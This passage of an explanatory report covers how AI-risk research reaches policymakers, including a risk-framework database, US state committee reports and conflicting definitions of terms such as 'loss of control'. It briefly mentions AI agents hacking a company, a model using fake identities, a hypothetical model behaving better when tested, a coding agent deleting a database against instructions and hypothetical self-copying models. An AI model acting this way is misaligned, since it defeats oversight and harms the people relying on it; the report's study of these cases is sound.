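# Briefing policymakers on AI risk: what fragmented evidence, unclear terms and uneven expertise do to agreement, and what helps

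## What does it mean to translate knowledge for policymakers?

Knowledge translation means turning research into something decision-makers can find, understand and use. Much of the vocabulary comes from health care, where research funders noticed that new findings often failed to reach practice on their own. CIHR, Canada's main funder of health research, includes four activities in the term. Synthesis puts a study in the context of others on its topic, dissemination fits the message to an audience, exchange is researchers and users learning from each other, and the fourth activity is the ethical application of what they have learned. Some research teams plan all this for the end of a project, while others involve future users as partners from the time they frame the research question.

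People who make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge risks ranging from AI-assisted hacking to a loss of control over advanced systems, using research that they did not do and often cannot check. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani spoke of "a deluge of content", including academic papers, company reports and news articles. It is unclear whether better translation of this material would bring policymakers closer to agreeing on which AI risks matter most, or at least help them act in compatible ways.

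One form of translation is the evidence synthesis, a structured summary whose writers follow stated rules for finding and selecting many studies. The best-known AI example is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which almost 100 experts wrote after a nomination process involving 30 countries. It is less rule-bound than a medical review, because the experts selected much of the evidence using their own judgement.

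A policy brief is a short document that presents research to policymakers. The Food Standards Agency's *Communication and Dissemination Mechanisms table* adds that a brief deals with one issue, avoids jargon and usually aims to influence what its readers think and do. A one-page document from the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new group in the US House of Representatives, has this form. Its central claim is that AI tools have sharply reduced the skill needed to mount a cyberattack (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

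A briefing is a meeting in which someone explains a subject to decision-makers and answers questions. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders convened one on AI for senators of both parties. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported that it was planned as a private hour with three guests: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated how OpenAI's software agents came to hack another company, Hugging Face.

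A knowledge broker is any person or body whose job is to link researchers and policymakers over time. *Visual brokerage*, a paper on communicating research through images, divides the work into finding and repackaging research, connecting researchers with users, and building people's capacity for later exchanges. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, does this for its own field by publishing policy papers and teaching policymakers alongside its research.

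### Who does the briefing

Scientific panels, such as the one that wrote the international report, are one source among many. Government institutes test AI models and publish the results, sometimes while legislators are away. The US Senate was in recess when news spread of a report from the UK's AI Security Institute about an Anthropic model that had taken on several fake identities (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Legislative research services, such as the Congressional Research Service in Washington and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology in London, work for the legislature itself and write for all parties. Think tanks contribute too; scholars from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace helped write the *Science* paper that Bommasani was explaining. Companies brief lawmakers on the products they sell. OpenAI contacted a number of congressional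 offices on 9 September 2026 to urge members to act, according to a Punchbowl News report cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Campaign groups may well hold the most meetings. ControlAI, which wants a global ban on superintelligent AI, had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Its UK staff use each briefing to advocate as well as inform, asking the parliamentarian to publicly support binding regulation (*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 2026).

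### Three uses of research

Policymakers use this material in more varied ways than researchers tend to assume. The sociologist Carol Weiss, who had worked with the US government for years, listed seven in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). Evaluation researchers later settled on three broad categories: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. Alkin and King trace the history of these categories in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*.

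In instrumental use, the kind most people picture, a finding settles an open decision. For example, a committee choosing which AI models must undergo safety tests might take its cut-off from a technical study. Weiss thought this seldom happens, given the conditions it requires. Someone must have a well-defined decision to make and the authority to make it, and the issue must depend at least partly on information. The findings must be clear-cut, arrive while people are still deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests. AI policy rarely meets these conditions because experts disagree on core issues, several committees and agencies claim jurisdiction, and some of the world's richest companies have a stake in the outcome.

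Conceptual use, which Weiss called enlightenment, changes how people understand a problem without settling any particular decision. She thought most social research influences policy this way. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* quotes her 1977 line that government officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves ..." If a briefing changes a senator's idea of AI risk from chatbots that give wrong answers to software agents that escape from test environments, the senator has used research, even if no vote on AI comes up that year. Weiss had some reservations about this kind of influence, because wrong generalisations spread the same way as right ones and sensational findings crowd out important ones.

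In symbolic use, a policymaker who has already taken a position cites research to justify it, or commissions a study to deflect criticism. Bommasani made a related point about AI, that people in other fields have used the demand for more evidence to block governance. A legislator who asks for more research on AI risk may be sincere or stalling, and listeners can't tell which from the wording. Still, Weiss saw some value in partisan use, because research is more likely to affect the outcome when somebody is ready to fight for it.

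Anyone who measures influence by counting citations in bills cannot tell whether the research changed anybody's mind, because a citation could come from any of the three uses.

### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

Sound advice often goes unused. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) offered an influential explanation in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, arguing that users need to see information as salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it is relevant to a choice the user actually faces, credible if the user finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and legitimate if the user sees the process behind it as fair and respectful of different values and interests.

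The argument starts with one scientist advising one decision-maker. The advice fails if it answers a question the decision-maker does not have. If a second scientist gives a conflicting recommendation, the decision-maker has to choose whom to believe. When there are more decision-makers, each will ask whose concerns shaped the study. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had the first problem. It addressed questions that held little interest for its main intended audience, the parties to the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it. The last problem arose in the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, when participants from developing countries began to question the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world.

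Credibility is a particular problem for AI. Few legislators can check whether a safety test was sound. Cash and colleagues observed that people who can't check the evidence themselves judge it by who took part, which organisation ran the work and whether interests could have influenced it. The company that built a model often knows the most about it and has the most to gain from a good result.

Improving one quality can weaken another. If a panel invites policymakers to help choose its questions, the answers become more relevant, but critics may suspect that politics has biased the science. Similarly, company engineers know the unreleased models that a panel on AI risk needs to understand, but including them can make the panel look captured by industry.

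The three qualities serve better as a checklist for people preparing advice than as a tested law. Cash and colleagues studied water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, and the wider project drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on crisis warnings. None of this work was an experiment, and none of it concerned AI. According to the 2002 paper, advice works only if it passes a threshold on all three qualities. The group's follow-up article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), says only that such efforts are "more likely to be effective". The stronger claim is hard to refute because the group declined to say where the thresholds lie, so after any failure one can find a quality that somebody thought was missing.

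### The chain from research to coordination

Several steps separate a piece of research from joint action on it. A policymaker has to receive the evidence, understand it, change a belief, change a priority, agree with others and coordinate with them. The process can fail at any of these steps, as an invented case shows.

Suppose researchers discover that a popular AI model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, so safety tests make it look safer than it is. They email a two-page brief to every member of a state legislature's technology committee. In one office, the brief goes to a shared inbox that an intern clears on Fridays. In another, an aide misreads "evaluation awareness", the researchers' term for the model's ability to detect a test, as meaning that the company knows about the tests. The member in a third office understands the finding but doesn't believe it because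 the researchers take money from a rival developer. A fourth member believes it but does nothing because her priority is two hospitals in her district that are about to close.

Two legislators, Ruiz and Park, might both make AI risk a top priority and still disagree about the remedy. Ruiz wants outside inspectors to test every model before release, while Park would rather let injured people sue afterwards. Even if Park came to support inspections, they might file separate bills that define "model" differently, and the session could end before anyone merged them.

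Policymakers do not always take the steps in this order. Some vote for a bill as a favour to a colleague, with their beliefs about AI unchanged. But the chain helps show where a failure occurred. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported that Congress returned from recess in mid-September 2026 to urgent warnings about AI and little agreement on whether or how to intervene. Sanders held the briefing that week. By the end of the month, talks on an AI safety bill had stalled between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he wanted to move forward, but "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". By his account, the process broke down at the agreement step, well after the evidence had arrived.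 The timing does not show that the briefing failed. Judging that would require knowing what the senators believed and how they ranked the issue before and after it.

Researchers rarely collect that kind of information, and most studies measure only the early links, those within one person or one office. *Assessing the impact of knowledge communication and dissemination strategies* (Chapman, Pantoja and colleagues, 2021) brought together 27 systematic reviews of attempts to get evidence to health policymakers and managers. Fourteen of the reviews assessed changes in knowledge, 13 the use of research, 14 decisions or behaviour, and one changes in policy. The outcomes listed do not include agreement or coordination among policymakers. Strategies that only widened the reach of evidence had no effect on its use in decisions, which is a reason not to assume that success at one link carries over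 to the next.

*The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, a review of six studies, concludes that written summaries are probably easier to understand than full reviews, but that their effect on policymaking is unclear. Trials of briefs sent to legislators test that effect more directly. *What works to promote research-policy engagement* (Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) identified 1,923 initiatives around the world that try to connect research with policy, and found evaluations for only 6 per cent.

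### Agreement and coordination

The last two links, agreement and coordination, are easy to confuse. Agreement means holding the same view of which risks matter most or what to do about them. Coordination means acting in ways that fit together. Ruiz and Park ended with agreement but no coordination. People can also coordinate without agreeing. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) describes an AI conference that featured both Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Bannon, a far-right media host. Two people can publicly support the same cause while disagreeing about most of politics, and perhaps about why AI is dangerous.

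Scholars of science use the term "boundary objects" for things that help people work together in this way. Several groups recognise a boundary object, and each can use it for its own purposes. *Applying gene flow science to environmental policy needs* gives maps, reports, contracts and risk assessments as examples. A standard form for reporting AI incidents could be another. A government worried about cyberattacks and a government worried about losing control of AI could both fill it in and read the results without agreeing on which danger is worse.

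Some joint action needs agreement, though often less than it seems. To pass a law, a majority has to accept the same text, but its members can have different reasons for accepting it. A briefing that doesn't change how any legislator ranks the risks might still help them coordinate, if it gives them a common definition or a draft clause that both sides can accept. A study that measured only whether their opinions had converged would find no effect.

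## How scattered is the writing on AI risk?

Policymakers can choose from dozens of overviews of AI risk, and these cover different risks. One might list the harms of chatbots, another the ways people could lose control of advanced AI, and a third everything from biased hiring to data centres' water use. The most thorough attempt to measure these differences is the AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. It collects frameworks, meaning documents that sort AI risks into categories, and records which risks each one includes. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI risk repository* how they built it and what it contained at the end of 2025.

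### How the researchers built the database

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven collections of preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". The search, citations and suggestions from experts gave them 17,288 records.

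People screened only 7,945 of these. Two researchers first labelled a random sample of 264 titles and abstracts as relevant or irrelevant. They gave the labels to ASReview, a program that ranks the remaining records by likely relevance and updates the ranking as its users work. They stopped once they had seen 50 irrelevant records in a row and had screened more than a tenth of the total. This method saves months of reading but can miss relevant papers. One of four papers that the team already considered essential was ranked several thousand places down, and they found it only when they switched to a different ranking model.

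The researchers read 91 documents in full and kept 43. To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks, covering several industries and places. The team excluded documents about a single kind of risk, sector or tool, and any not in English. Only 21 of the 43 came from the database search. The researchers found 13 more by following citations, and experts suggested the other nine. An official who relied on a keyword search would probably miss much of this literature, since a trained team with a registered plan missed about half of it that way.

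Next, the researchers copied out every risk category and subcategory in its original wording. If two frameworks both list privacy, the database has at least two entries for it, so its total is the number of entries rather than the number of separate risks.

Finally, the team sorted the entries, starting with an existing classification and revising it wherever an entry did not fit. They did this twice, because some frameworks classify risks by cause and others by the resulting harm.

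The causal taxonomy grew out of a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. For each entry, a researcher recorded whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. "Other" was available for unclear cases. The domain taxonomy started from a list of language-model risks that researchers led by Laura Weidinger at Google DeepMind had published in 2022. That list had no good place for failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems or races between developers, so the team added them. The result has seven domains:

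- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction, such as relying too much on a chatbot
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These domains divide into 24 subdomains. Suppose a framework warns that campaigners could use a language model to write fake news for political gain. In the causal taxonomy, this risk counts as intentional, caused by humans and occurring after release. In the domain taxonomy, it belongs under malicious actors and misuse, in the subdomain for disinformation and surveillance.

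### The coverage figures in 2024 and 2026

The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository came out in August 2024 with 777 entries from 43 frameworks, as MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* reported. The average framework covered about eight of the 23 subdomains then in the taxonomy (34 per cent), and the fullest covered 16 (70 per cent). According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), three later rounds added 13, nine and nine frameworks. The taxonomy also gained a subdomain for risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

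| | August 2024 | March 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 43 | 74 |
| Entries | 777 | 1,725 |
| Subdomains in the taxonomy | 23 | 24 |
| Average number covered | about 8 (34%) | 8 (33%) |
| Most covered by one framework | 16 (70%) | 20 (83%) |
| Entries that blame AI / humans | 51% / 34% | 42% / 38% |
| Entries about harm before / after release | 10% / 65% | 13% / 62% |

The 70 per cent maximum is therefore out of date, but the average has hardly changed, perhaps partly because several of the newest frameworks are specialised. One deals with robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, another with AI systems that do scientific research, and a third with public chatbots.

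The figures on blame changed more. In 2024, writers on AI risk seemed to blame the technology more often than the people who build and use it. Adding 31 more frameworks to the collection shrank the gap from 17 percentage points to four. A finding about "the literature" can therefore depend heavily on which documents the collection includes.

Coverage also depends on how finely the researchers divide the subject. In 2024 the average framework touched on 65 per cent of the seven domains but only 34 per cent of the 23 subdomains. Someone could therefore make the same documents look fairly coherent or fragmented by choosing which figure to quote. The sorting is also somewhat uncertain. A single researcher coded each entry, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would put the same risks in the same categories.

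### Two officials with different reading

Suppose two officials each read one framework, and each framework covers eight of the 23 subdomains in the 2024 version. If coverage were random, the two frameworks would share an average of 8 × 8 / 23, or about 2.8, subdomains. Only about one pair of frameworks in 76 would share none. Together, the two frameworks would cover about 13 subdomains on average, and neither official would have read about the other ten.

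Peter Slattery, who leads the project, described this sort of gap to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, saying that decision-makers might consult incomplete overviews and develop "collective blind spots".

In practice, frameworks cover some topics much more often than others. In 2024, 63 per cent of them discussed unfair discrimination and 61 per cent discussed privacy, while 12 per cent discussed competitive dynamics (the pressure to cut corners in a race) and 2 per cent discussed the welfare of AI systems. The chance that two frameworks picked at random both cover a subdomain is the share of frameworks that cover it, multiplied by itself. This is about 40 per cent for discrimination and far below 1 per cent for AI welfare. Adding up these chances for all 23 subdomains raises the expected overlap by about a fifth, from 2.8 to roughly 3.4 subdomains.

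Frameworks also borrow from one another. Weidinger's team published related reports in 2021 and 2022 that each cover 13 subdomains. Two sets of 13 chosen at random would have about seven subdomains in common, but these reports probably share many more.

The officials' own choices may matter most. Two people in a cybersecurity agency are likely to pick up similar documents, so their overlap could approach the full eight. The overlap between an official who works on cybersecurity and one who works on civil rights could be close to zero. Nobody seems to have measured which frameworks officials read, so 2.8 is only a baseline.

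### From gaps in coverage to disagreement

Differences between lists of AI risks don't show that officials disagree because they have read different ones. FM magazine's *Research uncovers 'critical' knowledge gaps in AI governance* made a similar mistake when it told readers that companies on average overlook nearly two-thirds of the risk subdomains. The researchers had measured documents, most of them by university authors, and had not examined what companies know or do.

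Gaps in coverage would cause disagreement only if an official read one partial framework, learned nothing about the missing risks from anywhere else, and ranked the risks differently as a result. The Repository gives evidence only that most frameworks are partial. Officials probably do learn about well-known risks elsewhere. They hear about job losses, for example, from newspapers, trade unions and constituents, even if they have never opened a framework that mentions them. They are less likely to hear about obscure risks, such as those from many AI systems interacting, which appear in only 7 per cent of the 74 frameworks.

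A framework may also leave out a risk because it falls outside the framework's subject, however important the risk is. One document in the 2024 collection, a survey of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), covers three subdomains, all in one domain. Toxic content and the environment are outside its subject, so their absence doesn't show what its writers think of either. The survey and a report on algorithmic discrimination can cover different risks without disagreeing.

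A count of mentions also doesn't measure severity, and the Repository doesn't record how likely a risk is or how much damage it could do. When 272 AI experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025, they put competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities among the five most likely to cause severe harm over the next five years. Only 12 per cent of the 2024 frameworks had mentioned competitive dynamics, and 20 per cent dangerous capabilities. A legislator who ranked risks by number of mentions would put both well below toxic content.

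Scattered coverage might even produce false agreement. Two officials who have read only about discrimination and privacy could easily agree that these are the main risks of AI, without knowing what they had missed. Giving them a fuller list might lead them to disagree. Different lists can also cause confusion by using the same word for different things.

### What US state committees wrote about

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares what policymakers write about AI risk with what researchers write. It found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports of five to 100 pages. The study compared these reports with research in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how computers affect them. As a stand-in for that research, it used the Repository, which held 65 documents in March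 2025.

Several researchers developed a set of codes from a sample of seven reports, and one of them then applied it to all 18. To compare risks, they counted only explicit warnings. For example, they counted a warning that somebody's data could leak, but not a statement that data privacy is important. They gave a passing remark the same weight as a whole chapter. One researcher matched each warning to the Repository's subdomains and discussed it with the others when necessary.

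| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

The committee reports and the research documents gave similar attention to discrimination and false information. They differed most on AI systems with goals of their own, which about half of the research documents mentioned but none of the 18 committee reports did. Only three of the reports warned about cyberattacks or weapons, though the article's text gives this as 13 per cent, which doesn't match any whole number of reports out of 18. The research documents covered transparency, and AI that works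 worse for some groups, much less than the committee reports did.

That last contrast is weaker than it looks because the two teams coded risks differently. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the one subdomain that fitted it best. Migineishvili and colleagues allowed several, so they counted a warning that biased data leads to unequal outcomes under both unfair discrimination and unequal performance. This would raise the states' figures, but it can't explain the omissions, which would look slightly larger if both teams had allowed only one subdomain per risk.

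The Repository is also an imperfect stand-in for HCI research, because it includes work on alignment and catastrophic risk that many HCI researchers would not recognise as their own field. The study is better read as a comparison with general writing on AI risk. Every document in the Repository was included because it classifies risks, whereas the committees also had other aims. Eleven wanted to help their state's economy benefit from AI, and ten wanted to improve government services. Their reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks in most sectors, and mentioned no risks from AI in agriculture.

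Ordinary factors could explain the missing topics. State governments run schools and police forces and regulate hiring, so they deal with unfair treatment directly, but they may regard weapons and runaway AI as federal matters. Most of the reports also date from 2023 to 2025, before the agent hacking incidents that alarmed Congress in 2026. The choice of advisers could also matter. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outside participants, of whom 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

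Incomplete reading could also explain the omissions, but the researchers did not interview committee members or find out what they had read. Leaving out a risk does not mean that a committee rejected it. Lack of transparency was one of the more common concerns, yet half of the reports did not mention it, and those nine states are unlikely to be content with AI systems that nobody can explain.

MIT researchers and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, have sorted more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents by the risks they cover, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). This much larger collection could show whether the gaps in the 18 state reports are typical, but not why they exist.

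## Do people mean the same things by the same words?

Two officials who have read the same overview of AI risk can still misunderstand each other, because many of the field's main terms have more than one meaning. "Systemic risk", for example, has two meanings that are almost mutually exclusive. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), systemic risks come from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities", whereas the European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".

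The report discusses job losses under systemic risks, and loss of control in a different section. The EU's Code of Practice, which helps AI companies comply with the Act, lists four systemic risks, including loss of control but not job losses. A British official and an EU official who both promise to prioritise systemic risk may therefore have different risks in mind. The report's glossary includes a warning about these conflicting uses of the term.

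### Other terms with several meanings

"Safety" and "security" overlap. In the scientists' glossary, a safe AI system is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", while a secure one is resilient to "technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks". By these definitions, an AI agent that attacks the company running it is mainly a safety problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) would call it a security problem, because it counts containing malicious agents as part of AI security. It adds that others use "AI security" to mean advanced AI's effects on national security.

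The meaning of "alignment" depends on whose wishes count. The glossary defines it as an AI system's tendency to act "in line with human intentions, values, or norms", and those humans could be developers, users or society as a whole. If a shop's chatbot follows an instruction to recommend expensive products to customers who ask for cheap ones, it is aligned with the shop but misaligned with those customers.

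"Control" usually means the ability to make an AI system behave as people want. An aligned system should be controllable, but safety measures might also control a misaligned one, so a company can truthfully say that its model is under control without having aligned it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, found that even writers who discuss loss of control at length often don't define control. Their own definition is people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If AI disrupted a town's food supply, the residents would have lost some control even if no AI system had disobeyed anyone. Chin and colleagues accept that, on this definition, the potential for such losses has long existed.

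"Frontier AI" refers to different models as the technology improves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 among its examples of frontier models from March 2025, but newer models have since overtaken both. Policymakers who want a fixed boundary have often set it by the number of calculations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ calculations, while President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10²⁶.

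The scientists' glossary defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". Matthijs Maas (2023), in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and found that writers use "AGI", "strong AI" and "human-level AI" inconsistently and interchangeably. Some think that AGI is in a sense already here. Two people could disagree about whether it is while agreeing on everything that current models can do.

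### Three definitions of loss of control

Regulators and legislators have begun to use the phrase "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, looked for a common definition but found none, either in writing on AI or in other industries. In aviation the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry that somebody has lost a radioactive source.

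Three of the available definitions come from documents that policymakers are likely to meet:

- **The EU Code of Practice** covers the danger that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The full entry, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, gives deception and self-replication among the possible sources.
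- **The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act**, a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, lists seven kinds of behaviour. One is acting "contrary to its instruction or programming", and another is subverting "oversight or shutdown mechanisms".
- **The International AI Safety Report 2026** covers scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer, and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible".

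Only the first of the following three incidents is real. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. In the second, a model copies itself to servers in several countries, and engineers can stop it only by shutting down those countries' data centres for a month. In the third, banks, courts and ministries gradually hand so many decisions to AI that people can no longer do the work themselves, though every system still follows its instructions.

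| Incident | EU Code | US Senate bill | 2026 scientific report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | Arguably yes | Yes | No |
| Runaway copies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual handover | Probably not | No | Only as "passive" loss of control |

Stix and colleagues argue that the database deletion fits the Code's definition because the user could not reliably direct the agent. A company's lawyer might reply that one failure doesn't prove that humans have lost that ability. The bill covers the incident more clearly, since the agent acted against its instructions. But its list ends with behaviour that is unpredictable "so as to be harmful to humanity", and the lawyer could argue that these words limit the whole list. The scientific report excludes the incident because control was easy to regain, and it distinguishes loss of control from the misbehaviour of present-day systems.

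The runaway copies count under all three definitions, but the scientists' glossary differs slightly from their chapter in requiring "no clear path to regaining control". A month-long shutdown is a clear path, though a ruinous one, so the incident qualifies under the chapter's wording but arguably not under the glossary's. The difference matters for emergency planning. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the chapter's wording and bases its framework on the distinction between cases where recovery is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible.

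In the gradual handover, no system disobeys anyone, so the bill does not apply. The Code probably doesn't apply either, unless "ability" means that people could switch the systems off and still cope. The scientists call this situation passive loss of control and leave it out of their main discussion. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "gradual, systemic changes" among the ways loss of control could happen.

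Even a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) concentrated on AI systems that seek power and resist correction. They reviewed 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on the evidence from models available up to mid-2025. A senator who hears in one briefing that loss of control happens all the time, and in another that the evidence for it is weak, could easily conclude that the experts contradict each other, when they are talking about different events.

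### A test for verbal disagreement

To find out whether a dispute is only about words, the two sides can replace the disputed word with their own definitions and see whether they still disagree. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the method of elimination.

Suppose Ruiz, one of the two invented legislators from the first section, tells a hearing that people have already lost control of AI, and Park, the other, replies that this has never happened. Ruiz is using the EU Code's meaning, that people have sometimes been unable to direct AI systems reliably. Park is using the scientific report's, and means that no AI system has escaped everyone's control in a way that was extremely costly or impossible to reverse. Each can accept the other's claim once it is spelled out, so they disagree only about what "lost control" means.

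Now suppose they both adopt Park's definition. Ruiz thinks such an escape is likely within ten years and Park thinks it very unlikely. Replacing the phrase doesn't resolve this, because they disagree about what will happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the same kind of disagreement among experts to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. A glossary cannot settle these differences, and Gekker and colleagues recommend documenting them rather than trying to remove them through definitions.

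The test is less decisive when people are writing laws, because they may be disagreeing about the definition itself. If a bill required developers to report every loss of control, Ruiz's definition would cover deleted databases, while Park's might produce no reports for years. The two could understand each other and still argue about the wording, since it determines what companies have to do. Banning the phrase would at least make it clear that they need to decide which incidents companies should report. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, partly defines these incidents by their results. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.

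### Renamed institutes and translated words

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with regulation that he said had held innovators back.

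Both governments were signalling new priorities, but it is hard to tell from the names how much the work changed. In 2025 the British institute published tests of whether AI models could carry out the steps needed to copy themselves, and the scientific report uses the results in its chapter on loss of control. Anyone who took "security" to mean protection from hackers would not expect such work. If we apply the test for verbal disagreement and replace "safety" and "security" with lists of the risks the institute studies, much of the difference seems to disappear. The decision not to focus on bias is still a substantive change.

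Translation can unintentionally cause a similar problem. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, as in the ordinary phrases for food safety and national security, so a translator has to choose between the English words each time. One of China's main guidance documents is titled the AI Safety Governance Framework in English, but a reader of the Chinese title could equally expect a document about security.

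The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. If American and Chinese diplomats agreed to cooperate on "AI safety", and the Chinese text said *anquan*, the Americans might think they had promised to share research on preventing accidents, and be surprised when their counterparts wanted to discuss defending networks. This misunderstanding is plausible but not documented. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* have the same double meaning, so the EU faces the problem within its own laws, which are equally valid in 24 languages.

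### When vague words help

Diplomats sometimes choose vague words on purpose, because governments that would reject a precise sentence may sign a vague one. They call this constructive ambiguity. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and other countries signed at a British summit in 2023, recommends considering a "pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach". A government that wants to license AI models and one that wants no new rules can both call their policies proportionate. The declaration still had some value, since it committed the signatories to keep talking, and they met again in Seoul the following year.

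Ambiguous wording can cause disputes when somebody has to apply it. In 1967 the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text does not say "the territories", so it is unclear whether Israel had to withdraw from all of them. The French version reads more naturally as meaning all. The wording made agreement possible, but governments have argued about its meaning ever since.

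Vagueness is safer when everyone knows about it, as when diplomats settle on "proportionate" knowing what they have left open. The first section described boundary objects, which help groups work together even though each uses them for its own purposes. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, contrast these with "counterfeit" boundary objects, where each group wrongly believes that the other reads a term the same way. "Learning" is one of their examples. Engineers reasonably say that a model learns because training changes its internal numbers, but those numbers usually stay fixed after the model is released. A regulator who hears that an AI agent "learns" might expect it to stop repeating a mistake after somebody corrects it, and so approve a weaker safeguard.

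When a law uses an unclear term, someone eventually has to decide what it means. The AI Act gives different duties to providers of AI models and providers of AI systems, but the boundary between the two is unclear. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model". They traced most of the official definitions to OECD documents. The OECD's successive revisions made the ambiguity worse.

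A dispute in Italy shows why the boundary between a model and a system matters. In 2023 the country's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, partly because of the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. The authority let the service return after OpenAI told users more about how it handled data. That changed the system, meaning the service people use, but the personal data may have remained in the model.

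Precise wording can fail as well. Maas gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned countries from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead through space without technically putting it in orbit. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by its speed, and officials had to update the figure six times within a decade. A vague term can stay usable as technology changes, and Maas points out that nobody considers energy policy meaningless because "energy" lacks exact boundaries. But "energy" only names the subject of the policy, whereas a rule that carries fines has to be clear enough for a company to know whether it applies to them.

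### Does the confusion do harm?

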